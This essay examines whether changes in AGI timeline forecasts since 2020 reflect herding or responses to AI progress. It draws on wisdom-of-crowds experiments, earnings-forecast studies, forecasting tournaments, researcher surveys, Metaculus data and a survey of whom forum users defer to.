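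Even that slight fall may have been luck. On the murder question, the students' first answers averaged 838 because a few guessed far too high, while the median was 170 and the true figure was 198. Most first answers were too low, so students who saw an average like this moved up and came closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues point out that two errors in opposite directions partly offset each other, which might not happen with other questions.

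The two teams also care about different kinds of accuracy. Suppose AGI arrives in 2036, and Ann had said 2030 and Ben 2050. Ann was off by 6 years and Ben by 14, but their average of 2040 was off by only 4. In general, the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers, which here is 116 − 100 = 16. If Ann and Ben talk and both settle on 2040, each is now off by only 4 years, but their average is unchanged, and a third person who hears them agree may be much too confident. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data found this kind of individual improvement, according to Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, which has the same title as the 2017 paper.

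*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 participants and traces much of the conflict between findings on social influence to how the first guesses were distributed. When a few people guess absurdly high, their guesses dominate a simple average. Giving extra weight to one person chosen at random then usually helps, because that person is unlikely to have made one of the extreme guesses. When guesses are spread evenly around their centre, the extra weight loses some of the information in everyone else's guesses.

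Timelines are lopsided too, but a few extreme dates barely move their median. Taking the median therefore already removes most of the distortion that a dominant forecaster might correct.

The benefit that Becker and colleagues found depends on accurate people sticking to their estimates. This is plausible for sweets in a jar, where someone who has counted carefully has reason to trust the count, but it may not hold for AGI. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory tests where a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently and wrongly. If the date of AGI is a tricky question, the people who stick to their estimates will make the others less accurate. Becker's dissertation adds that on yes-or-no questions, confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already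 right.

### Earnings forecasts with and without the crowd

Predicting company earnings is more like AI forecasting than guessing the number of sweets in a jar is, because the forecasters choose their subject and many of them know it well. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other volunteers predict companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang could see whether each user had opened the page of other people's forecasts before making one. Across 38,115 forecasts, users who had looked relied less on their own information and were individually more accurate than users who had not, but the group's average became less accurate as more people looked.

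Seeing someone else's forecast can make a person's own forecast more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share. From their own information, Ann would forecast $1.20 and Ben $0.80, so their average would be exactly right. But Ben sees Ann's forecast first and forecasts $1.00, halfway between hers and his own. His forecast is now exactly right, but the average has risen to $1.10 because he no longer makes an error that cancels Ann's.

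Users may have looked at other people's forecasts mainly when they knew little, which would make the comparison unfair. Da and Huang therefore ran experiments with Estimize in 2015, hiding other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. The blind forecasts were individually less accurate than forecasts that other users made at about the same time with the page open, but their average was more accurate. Each blind user could then look at the page and revise. The blind average was more accurate than the revised average for ten of the 13 stocks in the pilot, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Estimize hid the crowd's forecast from everyone that November, and the average forecast became more accurate over the following year.

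The earlier herding had done limited damage. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) notes that even when users could see each other's forecasts, their average was more accurate than Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time. One reason may be that users, like the urn players, trusted their own information more than an ideal reasoner would have. Such overconfidence makes individuals somewhat less accurate but gives the group new information.

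Da and Huang also studied the users whose forecasts others viewed most. These influential users were no more accurate than anyone else, but people gave less weight to their own information when an influential user's forecast was on the page. If the influential users were too optimistic, later forecasts did not correct the error, so it stayed in the final average. Da explained in Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd* that the effect was largest when influential users forecast early.

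Estimize users' combined forecasts were more accurate when users could not see each other's forecasts, while the online guessers became more accurate after seeing their neighbours' estimates. The guessers all revised at the same time, and each saw only the average estimate of four people they had no reason to defer to. Estimize users forecast one after another, with the early and popular forecasts on display. AI timelines also tend to spread in sequence, from well-known forecasters to newcomers. The comparison with earnings is weaker in another respect, because an analyst who copies a bad earnings forecast finds out within weeks, much sooner than someone who copies a bad AI timeline.

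Other research also suggests that findings from one setting may not hold in another. *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision* describes a large online experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, with 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, in which communication made crowds less accurate in some cases and more accurate in others. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that the result depends on how varied and how accurate a group's initial opinions are. Nobody knows how accurate the present range of AGI forecasts is, so we can't infer from these experiments whether discussion has made it more or less accurate. The experiments give stronger reason to expect that discussion has narrowed the range.

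### Four months of persuasion about AI

Organisers can check estimates of sweets and earnings against known answers and reward accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the largest risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term proxies for the outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on them with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

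Over several months, participants forecast first alone and then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and finally each team read another team's summary of its reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

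Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports minimal convergence over the whole tournament. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found so little convergence hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They thought it less surprising if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

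The refusal to move may also have been reasonable, since neither side had much cause to defer if it thought the other no better informed. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. On AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated progress, but superforecasters did so by more, so they would have done better to move toward the experts' estimates.

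In 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each, in an adversarial collaboration described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the questions their disagreement depended on. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Four-fifths of the gap in percentage points remained, and even the best short-term test they found would be expected to close only a small part of it. Both groups thought very powerful AI was likely this century, so they disagreed mainly about what it would do rather than when it would arrive.

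These results count against the idea that forecasters converge whenever they are in contact. In the guessing experiment by Becker and colleagues, most people moved their estimates about a third of the way towards their neighbours' average after seeing only that number. Months of argument about AI moved people far less. Anyone who thinks herding explains the shift in timelines since 2020 has to explain why it works across the whole field when it failed between two groups that were strongly encouraged to persuade each other.

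People plausibly herd towards those they already trust, and the tournament paired experts with superforecasters, each of whom had reason to doubt the other's ability to predict the future. An AI safety researcher who discounts a superforecaster's estimate may still accept a date from a colleague they have admired for years. The tournament results also don't show how far the experts had influenced each other before it began. If they had been reading the same essays since 2015, their first forecasts were already related, and experts who had already converged could appear unwilling to change their minds.

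Who took part also matters, because *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that most of the learning came from people who said they were undecided. Few of the tournament's AI experts would have been undecided about AI, but a student in the first month of an AI safety course probably is, and may quickly adopt a timeline that later takes years to change.

### A trial on timelines

No published experiment appears to have randomly shown some people a prominent forecaster's timeline while hiding it from others, though one would not be hard to run. Organisers could recruit newcomers to the subject, give them the same briefing on AI progress, and ask for their median year for AGI and their probability that it arrives by 2035. They could then show some participants a well-known forecaster's date without reasons, others the same date from an unnamed person, and others the forecaster's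 reasons without a name. A control group would see nothing more. Everyone would then answer the questions again.

Comparing the groups would show how much of any change in estimates came from deference and how much from persuasion. The organisers would not need to deceive anyone, because real forecasters disagree enough to supply both early and late dates. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo also revise their timelines several times a year, so the organisers could follow up by telling a random half of the participants about the next revision without giving the reasons for it. The participants who then move again should mainly be those who had been deferring.

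Such a trial would need more people than most of the experiments so far. If participants' median years have a standard deviation of 15 years, the trial would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-year shift, and about 3,500 for a one-year shift. Comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce these numbers.

An experiment that shows people a stranger's forecast in a single sitting would still miss the slow influence of friends and colleagues. To study that influence, introductory AI safety courses could randomly assign some discussion groups to read famous timelines in the first week, and others to read them only after writing down their own. A year later, researchers could ask participants in both sets of groups for their timelines, where they work and whose views they follow. Because members of a discussion group influence each other, the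 researchers would have to treat each group as a single observation. Becker and colleagues did this with their networks of 40 people, so the 520 people who each saw four neighbours' estimates provided only 13 observations.

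## What the record of timeline forecasts shows

Without such a trial, published forecasts are the best evidence of how forecasters behave. If forecasters had mostly copied each other, their dates should have bunched together, while the dates given by people outside the AI safety community should not have changed. Revisions should have followed influential essays more closely than they followed new AI results, and an outsider should often have been able to predict the direction of the next revision. None of these signs is conclusive, and they mean little unless the forecasts are comparable.

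### The main series and where they stand

The longest series of forecasts comes from machine-learning researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at major AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a very high bar because it includes physical as well as intellectual tasks. The researchers' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

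These dates depend partly on how the team asked and what it did with the answers. It asked some researchers for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can shift the forecast for the same event by 10 to 15 years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must also fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. The 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 is more trustworthy than either date, because the questions were nearly the same in both years. But the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, so part of the change may come from a different mix of respondents.

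Experts' dates haven't moved steadily earlier over the longer run either. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, in which the typical expert gave even odds that AI would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050. That is earlier than the researchers' dates in 2016 and 2022 and about the same as in 2023, but Müller and Bostrom polled different people and set an easier target.

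Grace's team surveyed researchers again in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* apparently reports that survey, and its subtitle includes the phrase "sooner than we thought."

Metaculus asks its users when someone will announce a general AI that can pass four tests. These include conversing with a judge who tries to expose it as a machine, and assembling a model car. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the users' median fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 over about a year ending in 2023. By February 2026 it was 2033. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that this was two years later than the median a year before. Later in 2026 the median was November 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks the car test makes the definition too strict, because it is then harder to meet than automating remote work would be. It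 also thinks the definition is too loose, because an AI could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Prediction sites are also less precise than their dates suggest. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects questions from Metaculus and Manifold. In June 2026 it listed a 55% chance of AGI before 2030, 72% before 2035, 80% before 2039 and 78% before 2040. The last two figures cannot both be right if the questions use the same definition of AGI.

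Superforecasters gave much later dates in the 2022 persuasion tournament. Their median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists was 20.5%, compared with 45.5% for the tournament's experts. According to 80,000 Hours, the superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under Metaculus's definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030.

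The newest series comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In spring 2026 the institute asked them about an AI system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chance reaches 50% around 2057, a figure interpolated from the dates they gave.

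| Group | Event | Earlier forecasts | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (in 2016), 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| Metaculus users | One system passes four tests, including assembling a model car | Mid-2057 (in 2022), October 2031 (in 2023), 2033 (in February 2026) | November 2030 (later in 2026) |
| Tournament superforecasters | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | None | 20.5% by 2050 (in 2022) |
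| Panel experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms nearly all professionals | None | 2050, if before 2100 (in 2026) |
| Panel superforecasters | Same as for panel experts | None | 2047, if before 2100 (in 2026) |

### The panel's scenario question

An earlier question to the panel shows how easily readers can misinterpret a forecast. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists which would best match reality. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a working day, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher. A panelist who expected less progress still had to choose the slow scenario, and its label may have suggested that nobody reasonable would expect less. A researcher at the institute replied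 that panelists only had to pick the closest scenario, and that some thought the slow one had already come true.

The critics' other, more serious objection was that the institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario, then reported the average answers as probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and that everyone will agree afterwards on whether it happened. Ben is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that half the panel will call it rapid. Both may answer 50%, but only Ann means a 50% chance of rapid progress. The average answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, are therefore not the probabilities of those scenarios. The institute accepted the point and corrected its wording.

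The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because panelists give a probability directly. They still have to predict their colleagues' verdict, however. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but expects most of the panel to deny it for a decade, should answer 2045.

### Whether forecasts drew together

In 2022, Metaculus users forecast mid-2057 and AI researchers forecast 2060. A year later, their forecasts were 2031 and 2047, 16 years apart. The two groups used different definitions, but neither definition changed, so the difference can't explain why the gap grew. The wider gap is hard to reconcile with the whole field copying one number. Metaculus users may still have been copying each other, since the site shows them the crowd's forecast.

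Superforecasters moved closer to experts. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' probabilities of AGI by 2050 were 25 percentage points apart, whereas on the 2026 panel their median years are three years apart. The people and the questions were different, so the panel's repeated question about AI's importance by 2040 gives a better comparison. On that question's scale, among those who answered both times, superforecasters were 0.36 points below experts in mid-2025 and 0.17 below them nine months later. The gap between the public and experts grew over the same period, from 0.68 points to 0.81.

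The superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, whose forecasts the institute publishes. Or they may have changed their forecasts without looking at the experts' answers, because they noticed that AI kept beating their own predictions. Todd found that those predictions were further off than the experts'.

People within the same group still disagree widely, so any copying among colleagues has left large differences between them. In 2025 the institute asked its experts whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous maths problems, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

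Metaculus users' combined forecast of when AGI will arrive narrowed during 2026 because its median came closer, so the narrowing isn't evidence of herding. In February, the dates by which they gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance were four years apart. Later in the year, they were 2.6 years apart. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, this gap is always about 58% of the time left until the median, which works out at four years in February and about two and a half later on, almost exactly the gaps in the forecast. To find out whether users agree more than they used to, a researcher would need their individual forecasts.

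### People outside the AI safety community

Most researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences do not belong to the AI safety community, but their forecasts moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. They also revised their forecasts of particular skills. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, though AI could arguably do it already. If they had only been repeating a popular date for AGI, they would have had no reason to change their Python forecast. They seem to have been reacting, rather late, to what they could see AI doing.

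Superforecasters are an even better case, because the organisers of the 2022 tournament spent months encouraging them and the experts to persuade each other, with little success. By 2026, superforecasters on the panel gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, about twice what those in the tournament had given for 2050. Since experts' arguments hadn't produced this change in 2022, the most likely explanation is AI progress over the next four years. The superforecasters may instead have deferred to the experts after a delay, and some of the difference may come from changes in who was surveyed and how AGI was defined.

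The panel's economists and AI policy researchers also have different colleagues. The institute compared the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another, question by question. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the idea that economists are sceptical about AI and AI company employees are enthusiastic. The groups may not have reached their similar views separately, however, because they read many of the same newspapers, which by 2023 were quoting AI safety researchers on their front pages.

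Even so, the best evidence in the record that the shift is more than a fashion within AI safety is that people outside the community moved too. The public is a partial exception, since its average on the importance scale rose by just 0.07. But the public had seen plenty of excited headlines about AI, so it would probably have moved more if headlines alone had driven the experts' revisions.

### New results or new essays

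Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 was one of the most discussed works on AI timelines, yet the researchers' date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years between two surveys conducted before and after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the fall in the Metaculus date happened in roughly the same period. New AI systems therefore seem to have influenced researchers in general much more than Cotra's model, which many of them may never have read.

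*AI 2027* is a harder test of whether the crowd simply follows famous essays, because many Metaculus users probably read it. It came out in April 2025, yet over the year to February 2026 the median Metaculus forecast shifted to a date two years later. If the crowd were following the essay, we would expect the date to have moved earlier.

One explanation is that Metaculus forecasters follow the *AI 2027* team rather than the essay. The team pushed its forecasts back by several years in December 2025 and moved them earlier again in spring 2026. The Metaculus median also moved later and then earlier. But progress in AI could explain both sets of changes if it was disappointing in 2025 and impressive in 2026. The forecasts were taken months apart, so they don't show who moved first.

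Daily forecasts could provide better evidence of deference. A researcher could list the dates of major model releases and major essays, without looking at the forecasts, and then compare how far the Metaculus median moved in the week after each with how far it moves in an ordinary week. Essays published when little else was happening would be the most useful, because people often write about timelines in response to a new model. Even a large movement after one of these essays would not prove deference, since the essay might contain a good argument.

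### Revisions that someone could have predicted

Suppose Ann thinks that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. Her median arrival date is about 13.5 years away, because the chance of no AGI by then is 0.95^13.5, or about one half. If a year passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median is still 13.5 years away, so the date moves back by a year. She can keep putting AGI off like this without being evasive, because her estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed.

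How far a forecaster's median date for AGI slips after a year without it depends on what she believes. If she thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years, and certain to arrive by the end of them, her median would slip by only half a year. If she suspected that AGI might be much harder than it looks, a year without it would strengthen that suspicion, and her median could slip by several years. The passing of time alone can never make her median earlier, so a move to an earlier date must come from news, a better argument or someone else's influence.

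By this standard, some forecasts have moved earlier by more than their dates suggest. In 2016, the researchers' date was 45 years away. Had it stayed 45 years away, they would have said 2067 in 2022. They said 2060, about seven years earlier, so they expected faster progress than before even though their date had barely changed. The Metaculus date was late 2031 in 2023 and late 2030 three years later. At a constant yearly chance, it would have slipped to 2034. Most of the fall in the Metaculus date came before the end of 2023, but something has kept pushing it earlier since then.

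The Metaculus median fell by about 26 years in a single year, but a change that large doesn't by itself show that the forecasters were irrational. Suppose they had considered only two possibilities, a "fast" world in which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and a "slow" world in which it has a 1% chance. If they thought the fast world 30% likely, their median would be 35 years away, roughly where it was in 2022. If they thought it 86% likely, their median would be eight years away, roughly where it was in 2023. To move from 30% to 86%, they would need evidence about 14 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. About three independent pieces of evidence, each right 70% of the time, would be nearly enough, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 could plausibly have supplied that much.

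An older worry is that forecasters always place AGI at a convenient distance. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Such a date is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that nobody will soon hold the forecaster to it. Forecasters might also have copied it from each other. But the clustering doesn't show that anyone was insincere, because a person who gave AGI a constant chance of about 3.4% a year would always put even odds on it arriving within 20 years. Still, a person who had said "20 years" every year since 1952 would have done badly, since that yearly chance implies only a one-in-eight chance of reaching 2012 without AGI.

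The researchers in 2023 and the panel experts in 2026 each gave a date 24 years away. Both forecasts fit the old habit closely, unlike the Metaculus date, which was about four years away.

Since median forecasts move later even when people reason perfectly, a proper test uses the probability of AGI by a fixed date. If Ann thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, she gives it a 54% chance of arriving within 15 years. If a year passes without AGI, she gives it a 51% chance of arriving by the same date. The 5% chance that AGI would have arrived that year, raising her probability to 100%, exactly offsets this small fall. Her expected revision is therefore zero, as it should be for a rational forecaster.

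Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this principle into a statistical test in 2021. They add up the squares of all the changes in a person's probability and call the total movement. They measure uncertainty as the probability multiplied by one minus itself, which is highest at 50%. If people update correctly, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty, on average across many questions. For example:

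- If Ann goes from 50% to 80% in one step, her movement is 0.09. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also 0.09.
- If she then goes back to 50%, her movement is 0.18 but her uncertainty hasn't fallen at all. People who do this often are overreacting.
- If she goes from 50% to 80% in three equal steps, her movement is only 0.03. People who do this often are updating too slowly, because anyone who saw the first step could have guessed the next.

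The test suits AGI forecasts because it doesn't require knowing whether the event happened. The Metaculus medians give a rough example. The users' chance of AGI by 2031 was about 50% in February 2025, about 37% a year later (by interpolation), and about 50% again later in 2026. Movement was about 0.03 and uncertainty didn't fall, which looks like overreaction. But one question can't show whether the users overreacted, because a perfect forecaster who got evidence against AGI by 2031 and then evidence for it would have left the same record. The question's 1,900 forecasters don't provide 1,900 separate tests, since they were all predicting the same event and had mostly seen the same news.

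Forecasts on shorter-range questions give more evidence of slow updating. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, but AI seems to have done it about 28 years earlier. In spring 2026, the panel's three groups expected that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take people three to four hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had reported a model that could do this for tasks of just over three hours.

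Todd gives a plausible reason for such errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the uncertainty, and would have looked wise if progress had slowed. Forecasters are updating slowly only if they keep choosing the midpoint after the faster trend is well established. Todd thinks he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025.

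People who follow AI closely may be less prone to it. The research group Epoch AI looked at a survey about AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly on target for benchmarks of AI research skills. The respondents were largely junior AI professionals who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

Double counting should have pushed beliefs that started below 50% further down. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 well below 50%, and their estimate has since risen. This is one case of evidence against the idea that they had merely been amplifying their own first opinion.

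### How imitation can pass for a response to news

Suppose a new model comes out in March. Five forecasters study it and move their median forecasts from 2040 to 2035. In May, five others make the same change. The second group may have needed two more months to study the model, or they may have copied the first five. Their forecasts would be the same in either case, and a yearly survey would not show that they changed them later.

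Copying can also make a crowd look more careful than it is. If the first five forecasters read the evidence well, anyone who copies them will also appear to respond to new results in the right direction and by the right amount. The crowd's forecast could then pass every test of rational updating even if half its members had never looked at the evidence. The record is therefore better evidence that someone was responding to AI progress than that most people were.

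Researchers can tell the two explanations apart when prominent forecasters change their minds for reasons other than public news. The *AI 2027* team's revision in December 2025 is a good candidate, because it came with a rebuilt forecasting model rather than a new AI system. If Metaculus users who follow the team changed their forecasts to later dates that month and other users did not, the followers were probably relying on the team. Metaculus records when each user changed their forecast, but a researcher would also have to ask users whose opinions they follow.

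## Surveys of whom people defer to

In October 2022, Sam Clarke suggested that everyone's knowledge of AI timelines might come from the same ten people, and posted a short survey to find out who they were. Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered it.

A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* had asked friends and online contacts where they got their timelines. Most could not or would not explain, and some said only that they had heard a lot of people saying the same thing. The commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI would soon reach a certain milestone because smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The people repeating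 the prediction had relied on a good source, but their agreement added little evidence beyond his statement.

### Whom the respondents named

Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on the subject. Respondents could answer "myself" if they relied on their own independent impression. "Myself" and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each of these four was mentioned at least about twice as often as anyone lower on the list.

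These ratios set upper limits on the counts. The 91 respondents gave at most 273 answers. If nobody gave the same name twice, Cotra had at most 91 mentions, so Kokotajlo and the others in the second group had at most 45 each. Any source further down, including Metaculus, had at most about 16, because a higher number would push the total above 273. Fewer than one in five respondents therefore named any given source outside the top six answers.

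Clarke also tried giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the same names stayed at the top. Neither method measures how much anyone deferred. If Ann takes 90% of her timeline from Cotra and 5% each from Christiano and Karnofsky, and Ben takes 40%, 30% and 30% from the same three people, their answers would be identical.

Some of the people named rely on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke grouped them into clusters. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's Biological Anchors model in an Open Philanthropy cluster. He put Yudkowsky in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Kokotajlo in one of his own. The five most-named people belong to three clusters. A respondent who listed Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky named three people from the same cluster, but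 may have felt well advised by three experts.

This fits Clarke's guess of ten people only loosely. He had expected less variety in the names and fewer people relying on themselves. The variety also led him to think that someone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than he had supposed. In a more recent forum discussion, a commenter counted six clusters of people who worry about existential risk and considered only a few people in each to be key thinkers. That would make perhaps twenty people, but this is also a guess and concerns a broader subject than timelines.

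The people at the top of Clarke's list also disagreed with each other. One respondent remembered Cotra's date as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five or seven years away, which puts them at least a decade apart. If everyone had adopted the date of the person they named first, the forums would have split into groups with different dates. Deference to these people could have reduced the number of different views, but it couldn't by itself have produced agreement on one date.

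### How far to trust the answers

Anyone could take the survey, and Clarke thinks the respondents probably weren't representative even of forum users. He advertised it in a post about the dangers of careless deference, which may have attracted people unusually aware of where their views came from. He also suspected that people with independent views were keener to respond, because having an "inside view" is a mark of status on these forums. Another user replied that anonymity wouldn't remove this bias, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. The user suggested treating the results as answers to the question "Who do people claim to defer to?"

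One respondent later thought they might have claimed an inside view when they really had "confusion and disagreements with others' methods for forecasting", plus intuitions picked up from the people around them. They wrote that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had indirectly influenced them, although they would have given both forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

Clarke also suspected that some of the less famous people on the list were themselves deferring to the famous ones. Together, these two problems could hide a lot of deference. Suppose that of 90 people, 30 say they rely on themselves, 30 on Cotra and 30 on various friends. If ten of the first group have unknowingly absorbed Cotra's date, and 20 of the third group rely on friends who got theirs from her, then 60 people depend on Cotra rather than 30. The published answers are anonymous, so readers also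 can't tell whether people defer in circles, with Ann deferring to Ben and Ben to Ann.

On the other hand, the survey may have counted some persuasion as deference. Clarke asked for names, not reasons, so someone who had read Cotra's report closely and found it convincing may still have named her. Most people's views are probably a mixture of the two. One commenter on Clarke's original post named Matthew Barnett as a reason for expecting AI later, but had also moved toward expecting it sooner after noticing some possible quick improvements in AI and hearing several people say it was coming soon. The commenter had assessed the improvements alone, but had to guess at those people's reasons, so that part of the change was deference.

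Respondents may also have meant different things by "defer". Another commenter pointed out that adopting an expert's probability is different from treating it as evidence. Suppose Ann gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance and then hears an expert say 80%. If she adopts the expert's figure, she goes down to 80%. If she treats the expert as a second witness with separate evidence, she multiplies her odds of 9 to 1 by the expert's 4 to 1 and goes up to 36 to 1, or about 97%. She could truthfully list the expert in either case. Someone in the same discussion suggested showing people another person's forecast and checking whether they multiply odds in this way. But multiplying would double-count any evidence both people had seen.

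Epoch AI asked its staff, who study forecasts professionally, how much weight they would give to various published timelines. It scored explicit models separately from the judgements of crowds and notable individuals. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Clarke's results, noted that Epoch's staff gave more weight to Metaculus and to the forecasting team Samotsvety than Clarke's respondents did, and less to Cotra. Cotra may therefore have led on the forums partly because forum users knew her work well. But Epoch asked which forecasts deserved trust, while Clarke asked which people respondents actually followed, and the same person could answer these questions differently.

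Clarke was glad that his respondents gave little weight to Metaculus and to the big surveys of AI researchers. He argued that many researchers seemed to have given inconsistent answers in those surveys, and that forecasting AGI is neither their job nor a skill they practise. If he is right, at least some of the deference on the forums was based on good judgment about whom to trust.

### Whether deference made timelines longer or shorter

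Kokotajlo had already collected some evidence about this in a 2021 post called *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He asked readers to imagine that computers had become 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, faster in 2016, and to estimate the chance that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. To help them, he described five projects this would have made possible, including a neural network as large as a human brain, trained on thousands of video games and the whole internet, and a simulation of evolution on a virtual planet. He then polled readers on their inside view, asking them to ignore peer disagreement, unknown unknowns and their own possible biases.

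The poll asked for a probability instead of a date, but that probability is an important input to Cotra's model for estimating the date. Cotra's best guess was about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that someone who put it at 80% and accepted the rest of the model should have a median of around 2040 instead of 2050. His case for earlier dates therefore used Cotra's model too, so his views were less separate from hers than Clarke's clusters suggest.

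In a later forum discussion, Kokotajlo recalled that he had asked people for both their inside views and their all-things-considered views, and that the inside views implied notably shorter timelines. He gave no figures and called this weak evidence. If a typical reader had said 80% on the inside view and 65% overall, the difference would equal roughly five years by his own conversion. Deference would then have been making timelines longer, whereas people who worry about herding in AI safety usually fear that it makes them shorter.

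However, an inside view can differ from an all-things-considered view for reasons other than deference. Kokotajlo's inside view was 99% and his overall answer was 90%, which lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to 9 to 1. He made the change partly to defer to others, but also to allow for possibilities he hadn't thought of and because he considered his inside view obviously overconfident. He might have lowered his answer considerably even if nobody else had an opinion. Readers who made the same adjustment may also have been correcting for overconfidence more than they were deferring.

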